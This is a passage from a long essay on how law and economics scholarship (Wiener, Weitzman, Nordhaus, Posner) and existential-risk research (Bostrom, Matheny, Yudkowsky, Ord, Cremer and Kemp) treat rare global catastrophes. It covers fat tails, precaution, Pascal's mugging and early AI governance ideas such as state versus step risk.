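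The second cause is "mass numbing", in which sympathy does not grow in proportion to the number of victims and may even shrink. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* cites a study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) in which participants could donate part of their payment. They gave about twice as much to a single named African girl as to a cause described by statistics about millions of hungry people, and adding the statistics to the girl's story reduced donations. Another cited study, by Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013), found a similar fading of compassion for animals, though only among people who were not environmentalists. These experiments measured charity towards strangers, so it is less clear whether people are equally numb to a disaster that would also kill them and their children.

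The third cause, underdeterrence, concerns law and politics more than psychology. Courts normally discourage dangerous conduct by making those responsible pay for the harm afterwards, and voters can remove a careless government. Both threats depend on someone surviving to impose the punishment and someone surviving to suffer it.

The threat of liability weakens even for disasters far smaller than human extinction. Suppose that a company worth $1 billion runs a project with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, and a purely self-interested owner would spend no more than about that on safety. If the disaster would also destroy the courts, the owner has even less reason to fear a lawsuit. A regulator could charge the company in advance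 for the harm it could not pay for afterward, an idea that reappears in proposals on AI liability. To set the charge, the regulator would have to estimate the probability of the disaster.

Of the three, underdeterrence is the hardest to correct with information, because a company's managers may fully understand the danger and still have little reason to pay to prevent it.

### When experts worry more than the public

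In most disputes about risk, the public is more worried than the experts. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency compared the two groups' views of environmental problems. The public's leading concerns included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, but the agency's experts did not think either deserved high concern. Much of the legal scholarship of the 1990s grew out of such comparisons, and cost-benefit analysis seemed a way to restrain rules that fear had produced.

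Wiener argued that rare catastrophes reverse the pattern. The public reacts to dangers it has experienced, but astronomers and virologists can calculate dangers that nobody has experienced, so experts have to raise the alarm and analysis has to prompt action. His 2005 review had cited a precedent, the "prompt letter". The White House regulatory office, which had long restrained agencies, had begun using these letters to urge them to adopt rules whose benefits exceeded their costs.

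The reversal is plausible for asteroids. It is harder to establish in general, because the experts who speak about a catastrophe often chose to study it, and people who worry about a danger are probably more likely to study it.

Wiener's remedy is precaution, and he thought the best reason for it was the inability to learn from experience, not scientific uncertainty. A regulator who is unsure about a new food additive can allow it, watch what happens and withdraw it, but there is no second attempt after a catastrophe that destroys civilisation. This reason justifies precaution in fewer cases than uncertainty does, because almost everything is uncertain. It also doesn't require officials to decide whether probabilities exist. Wiener still wanted precaution to be optimal, not maximal.

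### Thin and fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) gave a reason why experts, too, may miss these dangers. He borrowed Posner's definition of a catastrophe, an event of very low probability that would do great and sudden harm, and examined what standard economic theory implies about such events.

His argument depends on fat tails, the pattern Farber described. Strictly, a probability curve has a thin tail if probability falls exponentially or faster as outcomes get worse, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, illustrated this with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He drew two curves, each giving an even chance of more than 3°C and a 15 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C.

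| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat-tailed curve | Thin-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

The curves agree in the middle, where scientists have evidence. At 10°C the fat-tailed probability is 20,000 times the other.

Weitzman thought fat tails should be expected in general. Even if the true curve is an ordinary bell curve, which has thin tails, scientists have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations, and they cannot rule out that it is wider than it looks. Averaging over all the possible widths produces a new curve with fat tails. More observations make the fat tail less important, but no finite number removes it, because data on extreme events are always scarce.

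### Why the expected loss has no limit

An infinite expected loss requires both a fat tail and risk aversion. Economists model risk aversion by assuming that an extra dollar matters more to people who have less. In a common version of this assumption, an extra dollar becomes 100 times as valuable to someone whose income falls to a tenth of what it was.

Suppose each disaster in a series leaves people with a tenth of the income that the last one left, and the value of an extra dollar rises a hundredfold at each step. If the probability falls a thousandfold at each step, the products of probability and value are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 0.12. If the probability falls only tenfold, the products are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. In Weitzman's model the probability eventually falls more slowly still, so the sum has no limit for any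 degree of risk aversion.

Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem". Taken literally, it means that a society should give up almost all its income to reduce the risk even slightly. He did not recommend this. He took the theorem as a warning that an economist who ignores the tail may be ignoring the most important part of the problem.

Weitzman thought most of his colleagues were doing so. Their models usually extended a formula for the damage from mild warming to temperatures nobody has experienced. In Nordhaus's climate model, 10°C of warming would reduce world output by 19 per cent. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2 per cent a year for two centuries, that loss would leave it 44 times its present size instead of 55 times, which is about the same as lowering the growth rate to 1.9 per cent. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had never meant the formula for such temperatures,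 but an analysis that uses it there nearly rules out catastrophe by assumption.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, granted that Weitzman had raised an important point about the choice of probability curves, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, set out his objections more fully and compared the problem to a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners who consider only earthquakes that come at least once a century might forbid houses within 100 metres of a fault. As they include rarer and stronger earthquakes, the right distance usually soon stops changing. In the case the dismal theorem describes, it keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres, 1,000 metres and beyond.

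Nordhaus objected that Weitzman's assumption about income near zero leads to absurd choices. If the world could deflect a killer asteroid for $10 trillion, the assumption implies that it should pay even if the chance of a strike were one in 10 billion, or far smaller. Real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when preventing them is extremely expensive, so the loss from ruin must be very large but finite.

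He also doubted that the tails are fat enough. He took ice cores covering 400,000 years as evidence that climate sensitivity cannot be much above 12°C, and a firm upper limit rules out the theorem in its strict form. Weitzman had anticipated this reply, writing that even if physics limits the warming, nobody knows how to put an upper limit on the damage it would do.

Nordhaus then examined output per head in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 and found that large collapses were surprisingly common. Falls of more than half made up 1.1 per cent of his observations. But larger falls became rarer so quickly that, by his formula, the theorem would require a risk aversion of about 4, more than economists normally observe. For the very worst collapses, his estimate implies a threshold of about 3.4, uncomfortably close to the usual values of 2 or 3.

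These data are also limited as evidence on Wiener's problem because there is no record of a global collapse. Every country in the sample collapsed while most of the world carried on, so it could trade, receive aid or send refugees abroad.

His most useful objection for policy was that the theorem does not include any policies. Even an unlimited expected loss does not justify spending if nothing can prevent the disaster, as Parson had argued against Posner's totals.

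### What happens when the loss is capped

Weitzman accepted that the loss must have some limit. He proposed treating the end of civilisation a little like an individual death, with a value of statistical life enlarged to cover a whole society. With a risk aversion of 2, the share of its income that a society should give up to remove a danger is

pV / (1 + pV)

where p is the probability of the catastrophe and V is the value of avoiding it, in multiples of a year's income. Ordinary estimates of the value of a statistical life come to about 100 times yearly income per person, and Weitzman thought the figure for civilisation was presumably much higher.

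| Value of civilisation, in years of income | Share to give up if the chance is 1 in 200 | Share to give up if the chance is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |

Weitzman gave the 83 per cent figure, and the other figures follow from his formula. The answer is no longer infinite, and for very small probabilities the formula is almost the same as multiplying probability by loss, the method Posner started with. But the answer now depends heavily on a number that nobody knows how to estimate, and on which Posner and Wiener had already differed by a factor of 70.

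In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, the MIT economist Pindyck (2010) used a simple model to show how much the results depend on capping the value of an extra dollar. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed probability curve that both put the chance of more than 4.5°C of warming at about 10 per cent. With the thin tail, an extra dollar of future income is worth on average 13 times as much as a dollar today, and with the fat tail it is worth infinitely more. If the value of a dollar stops rising at 10°C of warming, where people in the model have lost about 90 per cent of their income, the fat-tailed figure also comes to about 13. A cap at 20°C raises it to about 21. Pindyck concluded that the loss function matters as much as the probability curve, and that under some assumptions a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one. He knew of no data that could show which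 curve was right.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) regarded this sensitivity as his main point. He answered that a cap removes the infinity, but the result then depends on where the cap is set. He also noted that Nordhaus's own model used the risk-aversion assumption that Nordhaus criticised.

Nordhaus and Pindyck were right that the theorem does not establish an infinite loss, but a finite loss does not make the calculation reliable, as Weitzman argued. Weitzman's probabilities are more doubtful. In 2009 he put the chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming at about 5 per cent, partly by averaging the extremes of 22 studies. Nordhaus showed that this method exaggerates the extremes if the studies are independent, and Weitzman replied that he would find even 2 per cent disturbing. Later climate science has narrowed the range, and in 2021 the United Nations climate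 panel concluded that climate sensitivity is very likely between 2 and 5°C.

### Runaway computer systems

Weitzman's 2009 article includes "runaway computer systems" among perhaps half a dozen "nightmare scenarios" comparable to climate change. The others are biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics and nuclear proliferation. He cited Posner, Sunstein and Parson on these scenarios and suggested that each might deserve its own analysis.

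He then argued that climate change was the most serious, while admitting that this might be "little more than raw intuition". He defended the ranking against only two rivals, genetically modified crops and asteroids. The crops seemed unlikely to overrun wild plants, because natural selection has already tried countless combinations of genes. As for asteroids, astronomers know a good deal about their orbits and how often they have struck. He thought a climate catastrophe roughly 10,000 times as likely over two centuries as the largest kind of impact, although his figures give about 5,000.

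He did not compare climate change with runaway computers. His own test was how much theory and past data can limit the worst case. By that test, such machines would have ranked with climate change rather than asteroids, since theory and experience offered little information about them in 2009. Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement" in his closing paragraph, among the events that might call for attention to tails, but did not develop the point either.

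### Where the two accounts lead

Wiener and Weitzman both thought governments should act on some catastrophes before experience shows the need. Wiener attributed the neglect of these risks largely to public inattention, whereas Weitzman was more concerned that expert models left out the worst outcomes. Giving experts more influence should help with the first problem, but much less if the experts rely on such models. Weitzman therefore wanted economists to spend less effort refining the most likely forecasts and more on studying the extremes, and to tell politicians plainly how much their results depend on guesses. He thought a cost-benefit estimate could give a false impression of precision, though Wiener still regarded such analysis as the best available protection against bad priorities.

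Weitzman and Wiener also mean different things by the inability to learn. Weitzman means that people cannot learn the odds of a disaster beforehand, while Wiener means that they cannot learn from it afterwards. Astronomers can estimate the probability of a large asteroid impact fairly well, so it is a weak case for Weitzman's dismal theorem. It is a strong case for Wiener's precaution, because nobody could learn from an impact that killed everyone.

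Extreme climate change meets both tests, because warnings may come too late to act on. Weitzman estimated that about 35 per cent of any carbon dioxide people add to the air remains after a century and 20 per cent after a thousand years. In *Climate Change: Like an Asteroid*, Wagner and Weitzman called a policy of "wait and see" nothing but "willful blindness".

The difference is sharpest when a remedy also has a fat tail. Weitzman wanted urgent research on geoengineering, such as putting particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, as an emergency measure against runaway warming. He recognised that it might have nasty side effects and asked how anyone should compare the tail of climate change with the tails of geoengineering or nuclear power, but he did not claim to know. If the expected loss is infinite on both sides, the theorem cannot rank the options, which is the same complaint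 Sunstein made about the strong precautionary principle. Once both losses are finite, officials can compare the chance of ruin that a remedy removes with the chance that it adds, as Wiener asked.

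## What existential-risk researchers took from this work, 2002–2021

While lawyers and economists argued over how to price a global disaster, a small group of philosophers and technologists wrote about the end of humanity, drawing mostly on other sources. The group's founding text, *Existential Risks* by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), sorted dangers by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect each person). A thinner ozone layer is a global danger, but people can cope with it. A genocide is terminal for its victims but local. An existential risk is both global and terminal. By this definition the two world wars were not existential disasters, since humanity recovered from them. Posner's two-kilometre asteroid might not be one either, although it would kill 1.5 billion people.

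Bostrom's list of possible disasters overlaps heavily with the one Posner published two years later. Both discussed asteroids, engineered germs and strangelets, and used the story of the Australian mousepox virus. They differed most over superintelligent machines, which Posner set aside as a distant problem. Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the sudden ways humanity might die out, just ahead of engineered germs. His example was a machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculating device to solve it. He also wrote that it would be misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, though he described this as a subjective opinion.

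Bostrom's 104 references include nothing by Posner, Sunstein or Wiener. Posner's *Catastrophe* had not yet been published, but *Risk vs. Risk* was seven years old. Bostrom drew instead on nanotechnology researchers such as Eric Drexler, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and physicists and philosophers. He discussed the precautionary principle in a footnote that cites a handbook and an article in *Science*. He thought the principle's core wisdom was that people have to act on their best judgment of the risk, even if the danger later turns out to have been impossible. He added that stronger versions, such as those about the burden of proof, easily become too simple.

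Even so, Bostrom reached several of the lawyers' conclusions, some of them first. He wrote that trial and error, the usual way of learning to manage a danger, is futile against existential disasters. Wiener later made the inability to learn from experience his main reason for precaution. Bostrom also noticed that reviews of hazardous physics experiments often relied on researchers with a personal stake in the experiments, and he proposed a public watchdog with authority to commission reviews in advance. Posner made a similar proposal in 2004, after studying the Brookhaven collider.

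Bostrom's view of dangerous technologies resembles Graham and Wiener's account of countervailing risks. He doubted that any ban on a profitable technology would be fully effective, and with self-replicating machines a single violation could be fatal. Giving up technology would also be dangerous, because his definition of existential disaster includes a permanent halt to progress. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he wanted superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, because a superintelligence could help people build defences against nanotechnological weapons, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

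That is a risk trade-off with a catastrophe on each side, which Bostrom rederived without citing Graham and Wiener. He compared the two sequences by argument alone, whereas Graham and Wiener's method would also have required estimating how much risk each sequence adds and removes.

Much of this early discussion took place among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and some of them were hostile to precaution. In 2004 the philosopher Max More, a leader of the movement, proposed a "proactionary principle" to replace the precautionary principle. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable, places the burden of proof on people who want to restrict a technology, and requires them to count the opportunities a restriction would destroy.

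Sunstein would agree about the lost opportunities. But More's principle nearly reverses the Wingspread Statement and has a corresponding defect, because a fixed burden of proof favours one kind of error whatever the stakes. If only a disaster could prove that a technology is dangerous, the regulator can never meet the burden in time. Bostrom shared many of More's hopes for technology but was much more willing to restrict it. He thought a coalition of states might have to use force, as a last resort, against a country that developed dangerous nanotechnology without adequate regulation.

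### Maxipok and maximin

Bostrom ended the 2002 paper with a rule of thumb, which he named maxipok, for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole. They should "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster.

Suppose that a government can fund only one of two programmes. One would save 100 million people from a disease, and the other would lower the chance of human extinction from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent. Under Maxipok, the government should choose the second. A regulator who used Posner's count of 12 billion lives lost in an extinction would expect the second programme to save 12 million people, and would choose the first. Maxipok is therefore good advice only if extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive plus a similar number of descendants. Bostrom granted that people have other moral aims and did not present the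 rule as absolute.

Maxipok takes account of side effects, provided they are existential too. Because it concerns the total probability of disaster, it rules out a measure that adds more risk of extinction than it removes, as Wiener would. But following maxipok requires judging which policy leaves the lower total risk. Nobody can do that under Knightian uncertainty, the situation in which Sunstein was willing to consider maximin.

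Bostrom rejected maximin for a different reason from Harsanyi's. He argued that nobody can remove every existential risk. For example, a change in the structure of empty space could begin in a remote galaxy and reach the Earth at any moment. Extinction is therefore the worst case whatever people do. Bostrom concluded that under maximin everybody should start partying, because the rule considers only the worst case and so favors whatever would be best if extinction were imminent.

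This objection works against a maximin rule that counts every conceivable outcome. It works less well against the versions that Gardiner and Sunstein defended a few years later. Gardiner required the outcomes to be realistic, which might exclude the disaster from a remote galaxy, and Sunstein considered maximin only where a policy would remove the worst case.

### Who cited whom

The health economist Jason Matheny made the first clear connection between the two literatures. His 2007 article *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* cites Posner's *Catastrophe* and an article by Posner on catastrophic risks and homeland security. It probably also cites Wiener's 2005 review of *Catastrophe*, judging by the journal and alphabetical place of one reference. It does not cite Sunstein. In the introduction, reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation profile *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*, Matheny credits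 Posner with reviewing these risks and the failure of policy and traditional risk assessment to address them.

Matheny searched two databases of economics and social science and found virtually nothing on the cost-effectiveness of preventing human extinction. He suggested that this might be because people think extinction is impossible, inevitable or beyond their control, or think the problems of method can't be overcome. His own approach avoids one of the main faults Parson found in Posner, who had compared total spending with total expected loss. Matheny instead chose a particular measure and asked how much it would cost per year of life saved.

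In 2008 Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection by specialists on asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. Posner wrote its chapter on public policy, so the field's leading figures knew his work by then.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, contributed a chapter on psychology to the same volume. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* cites none of the three lawyers, but it anticipated two of the causes of neglect that Wiener set out in 2016. The first is the absence of examples, which Wiener called the "unavailability heuristic". Studies of flood plains had found that people treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. When dams and levees made floods rarer, people took fewer precautions and the average yearly damage rose. Yudkowsky inferred that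 people probably underestimate the risk of extinction because it has never happened.

The second cause is that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. Yudkowsky wrote that the human brain cannot multiply by six billion. He also suspected that people think about extinction as though they were discussing a film. Someone who would never hurt a child may then say that perhaps humanity does not deserve to survive. He admitted that his evidence for this was anecdotal and that nobody had yet run experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

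Yudkowsky had no counterpart to Wiener's third cause, underdeterrence. He reasoned that even "faceless corporations" need a world in which to pursue their profits, so if anyone destroys the Earth, it will probably be by mistake. By Wiener's argument, such mistakes may be likely even if the owners would be horrified by the result, because companies that could never pay for the damage they risk have too little incentive to prevent it.

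Yudkowsky described an experiment on liability in which Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people whether a city should have hired someone to watch a drawbridge that might block a river and cause a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76 per cent thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Of those who were also told that a flood had happened, 57 per cent found the city negligent. Warning people against hindsight made almost no difference. Courts may therefore punish too readily after an ordinary accident, though no court would exist to assign liability after human extinction.

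| Work | Posner | Sunstein | Wiener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | No; *Catastrophe* came later | No | No |
| Matheny, 2007 | Yes, two works | No | Probably, the 2005 review |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | No | No | No |
| *Global Catastrophic Risks*, 2008 | Wrote the policy chapter | No chapter | No chapter |

Judging by the table, early existential-risk researchers seem to have met the legal work mainly through Posner's book *Catastrophe*. This is understandable, since the book covered nearly the same list of disasters as Bostrom's paper, while Sunstein and Wiener wrote mostly about drinking water, nuclear power and car safety. But Sunstein and Wiener's work on these ordinary risks gave the fullest account of how precautions go wrong.

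### Three ways to count the future

Posner, Matheny and Bostrom all multiplied a small probability by the loss from extinction, but they counted the loss very differently. Posner valued it at $600 trillion, based on 12 billion lives.

Matheny supposed that humanity, with a population of 10 billion, might last another 1.6 million years, about as long as the earlier human species *Homo erectus* did. That would total 16 quadrillion years of life. He considered a $20 billion system to detect and deflect asteroids, which would halve a one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-level impact this century. The system would save 8 billion years of life on average, at a cost of $2.50 per year of life. American health programmes commonly spent tens of thousands of dollars to save one year of life.

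Under Posner's assumptions, the same $20 billion system does not look worth its cost. Halving a one-in-a-million chance of a $600 trillion loss is worth only $300 million. With Wiener's corrected loss of $42 quadrillion, it is worth $21 billion, slightly more than the system costs. With either figure, the benefits would easily exceed the cost if the system also stopped smaller asteroids, for which Posner estimated an expected loss of $12 billion a year. Stopping those asteroids would then be the system's main benefit, and Matheny left it out of his calculation.

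Bostrom considered a longer future in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, the future contains 10^16 human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would therefore save 100 million lives on average, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Bostrom regarded 10^16 as a conservative figure because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers.

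| | Future counted | Average gain from cutting extinction risk by 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Posner, 2004 | 12 billion lives | 120 lives |
| Matheny, 2007 | 16 quadrillion life-years | 160 million life-years |
| Bostrom, 2013 | 10 quadrillion lives | 100 million lives |

The gap between Posner and Bostrom comes from how they value future lives, not from better information. Posner knew of Kent's estimate of 100 quadrillion future people, ten times Bostrom's figure, and decided not to build on it. Bostrom's calculation assumes that an additional happy life in the distant future is worth as much as a life saved now. People who think that morality is about making existing people happy, and that creating happy people is optional, will reject that assumption.

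The calculation also assumes that humanity, once it survives the present danger, will probably last for the whole billion years. If a 25 per cent risk of extinction returned every century, humanity could expect to complete only about three more centuries, or 3 billion lives at a billion people a century. Bostrom's much larger total depends on the danger falling, which he thought might happen after a critical phase that humanity was approaching.

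Several researchers have continued Matheny's work. Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects?* builds directly on his asteroid estimate. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, an online summary of a paper by the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, lists similar studies of climate change and pandemics. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden cite Posner for the view that many measures to reduce existential risk are worth their cost under standard cost-benefit analysis, without any appeal to the distant future.

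### Pascal's mugging

In a 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky described a problem with very large totals. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers to kill a number of people too large to write out in digits. The threat is almost certainly a lie, but however small the chance that it is true, the expected loss from refusing exceeds five dollars if the number of victims is large enough. The stranger can always name a larger number, and the listener's confidence in the threat need not fall as fast as the number grows. Yudkowsky called the problem "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is a reason to believe in God.

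Bostrom turned the story into a short dialogue in 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with magical rewards. Pascal puts the chance that the man will keep his word at one in ten quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Multiplying these two finite numbers gives an expected gain of 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

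Wiener's 2005 remark about infinitesimal probabilities and infinite losses covered part of this problem. Yudkowsky and Bostrom added that finite numbers can produce an equally absurd result, and that someone may invent a danger to exploit the method.

The result is more absurd when extinction is counted as a larger loss. Suppose the mugger threatens to destroy humanity, and the listener puts the chance at one in ten quadrillion. At Posner's $600 trillion, the expected loss is six cents, too little to justify handing over a wallet. At Bostrom's 10^16 lives, the expected loss is one life, which American regulators would spend several million dollars to save. Limiting the loss therefore protects a decision-maker from the mugger only if the limit is fairly low. Posner's crude allowance for future people looks hard to defend as ethics, but it had this practical advantage.

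Existential-risk researchers can answer that their concern does not rest on tiny probabilities. Bostrom thought the total risk was at least 25 per cent, and experts took the danger of Posner's engineered plague seriously. This is a sound argument that the subject deserves attention, but a weaker defence of a particular project, whose effect on the total risk may be one in 100 million or less and may be impossible to check.

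### When the estimate itself is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), examined where the tiny probabilities come from. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is correct. The theory may be false, the model may leave something out, or someone may have made a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

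P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

The expert gives only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. When that number is much smaller than the chance that the argument is mistaken, the possibility of a mistake may contribute far more to the total risk than P(X | A) does.

"Probing the Improbable" used the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's newly built machine near Geneva, as its test case. The figures for the smaller collider at Brookhaven also show that a possible flaw in a safety argument can add more risk than the argument estimates. CERN's physicists had put the risk from strangelets at Brookhaven at no more than 1 in 500 million a year. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possible flaw adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, fifty times the published limit. The total is almost exactly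 the figure Posner had used in his case against the Brookhaven collider.

Yudkowsky had given examples of such mistakes in 2008. American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test in 1954 to release the energy of four to eight million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin concluded from several independent calculations that the Earth could not be 40 million years old, but it is more than a hundred times older than that. Yudkowsky suggested that when an expert puts the odds at a million to one without records or a well-tested model to support the figure, the real odds are probably closer to 20 to one.

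The formula is correct, but it depends on a number that is even harder to estimate. Nobody knows the chance that a collider would destroy the world if the safety argument were wrong. If that chance is 1 in a billion rather than 1 in 10,000, the possibility of a flawed argument adds almost nothing to the published limit. Critics had made a similar complaint about Weitzman's fat tails, that the result depends on what the analyst assumes about the unknown part.

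The practical advice, to add a second safety argument that does not share the weaknesses of the first, is more useful than the total. Doing so helps much more than making the original calculation more precise. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The Brookhaven and CERN teams both relied on the survival of the Moon, so one misunderstanding about cosmic rays could have undermined both studies. The advice partly answers Fischhoff, who had asked how anyone could judge spending on a risk without knowing its size, because a regulator can at least ask how many separate things would have to be wrong for the danger to be real.

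### Contact after 2010

In the 2010s the field's institutions began to notice the legal scholars. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014 to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies, included Posner and Sunstein in a 2015 reading list. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk hosted Wiener's public lecture on the tragedy of the uncommons.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, applied Graham and Wiener's approach in a 2019 article whose title uses their term, risk-risk trade-off. Bostrom had written in 2002 that a rocket with a nuclear bomb would stand a good chance of diverting an asteroid. Baum examined the side effects of such a programme, which Bostrom had not discussed. If other methods are available, such as hitting the asteroid with a heavy spacecraft, nuclear explosives may be necessary only for the largest asteroids or for those that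 astronomers discover late. Keeping the explosives ready might also affect the risk of war between the states that hold them. Baum could not establish whether that risk would rise or fall, so he reached no verdict on the policy. He considered the framework more valuable than any numbers he could put into it.

His result shows how hard it is to follow Wiener's advice for the largest risks. Astronomers can count asteroids, but nobody has a comparable record of how defence programmes change the chance of nuclear war. Wiener's formula subtracts one risk from the other, and the uncertainty about the nuclear risk is larger than the entire asteroid risk.

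Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) also discussed trade-offs of this kind in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which they had presented at Cambridge in 2016. They criticised researchers for concentrating on single events that could kill everyone, and borrowed a formula from disaster studies in which risk is the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. An engineered germ is a hazard, distrust of health authorities makes a society vulnerable to it, and crowded air travel exposes more people. Reducing a hazard may increase a vulnerability. For example, automated surveillance could help governments catch someone building a pandemic germ, but it could also help a totalitarian regime control its people or reveal the hidden weapons on which nuclear deterrence depends. They also warned that a neat technical fix can make politicians think they have dealt with a problem.

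### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

The most sustained criticism of the field's methods came from two of its own researchers. In *Democratising Risk*, first released in 2021, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's early papers. This approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that people should maximise total well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the distant future).

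Cremer and Kemp think that these values are built into the definitions of existential risk. Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential disaster, which would put a peaceful and equal society that lasted a billion years without much new technology in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord defined an existential risk more neutrally, as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He proposed that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot identify threats to a potential that nobody has yet described.

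Cremer and Kemp also doubt that these values are widely shared. In a survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association who answered a survey in 2007, 90 per cent were men. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view may be correct, but they object to letting a small group with unusual values, much of it at a few elite universities and funded by very rich donors, choose which risks everyone should run.

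They criticise the field's methods for "response risk", the danger that a recommended remedy will itself do great harm. They cite Bostrom's proposal that only extensive surveillance and policing might protect the world from some future technologies. An authoritarian state could exploit such measures, which makes this a countervailing risk in Graham and Wiener's sense. Bostrom's readiness in 2002 to override national sovereignty raises the same worry, and Waldron had made a similar point about the invasion of Iraq. Very large stakes make it easy to justify almost any precaution, and Cheney's one per cent doctrine had shown how officials can use that reasoning.

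Posner's work offers one reply to Cremer and Kemp's objection about values. His case for spending more on asteroids did not require transhumanism, space settlement or any view about the year one billion, since he counted 12 billion lives and deliberately priced them low. People with very different values can therefore agree that governments neglect extinction. Cremer and Kemp accept this much, writing that there is a strong case for worrying about extinction under different moral theories. But Posner's argument cannot support the stronger claim, implied by maxipok, that a tiny reduction in existential risk should outweigh the prevention of enormous disasters that humanity would survive, so their objection still applies to that claim.

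They propose to separate the scientific study of catastrophes from the ethics of extinction and of humanity's future. This would help with questions such as how often asteroids strike, but the choice of what to do would still depend on values, as the history of Posner's figure of $50,000 per life shows. They acknowledge that all risk analysis is partly subjective.

To address the rest, they propose letting many more people take part in the decisions, through public deliberation and surveys. If Wiener is right about why the public neglects rare catastrophes, a representative assembly might give these risks even less attention than the experts do. Supporters of deliberation can answer that citizens who spend several days studying the evidence may judge differently from those who answer a telephone poll.

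## The same arguments in AI governance, 2014–2026

Cremer and Kemp warned that a remedy for a catastrophic risk may itself do great harm. In AI governance, the disputed remedy is usually to halt or slow the development of more powerful systems. People debating it have returned to questions that Wiener and Sunstein had treated at length: what new risks a precaution creates, who has to prove what, and how much it is worth giving up to keep a choice open.

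Many writers on AI governance started afresh. In an early paper on the subject, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) listed the features they thought set superintelligence apart from other policy problems, and derived their policy aims from that list. Researchers who begin with what is new about a technology have little reason to consult earlier legal scholarship on risks such as sweeteners and smog.

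### State risks and step risks

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) asked whether humanity should want machines far more capable than people to arrive earlier or later. His answer depends on a distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from remaining in some condition and grows with time, as a soldier's risk of being shot by a sniper grows the longer he keeps his head above the parapet. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as crossing a minefield, and does not depend much on how long the transition takes.

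Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks. Bostrom thought creating superintelligence might be a step risk, at least if it happened quickly. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that people have some reason to end a state risk as soon as possible, but that there is no general presumption for or against postponing a step.

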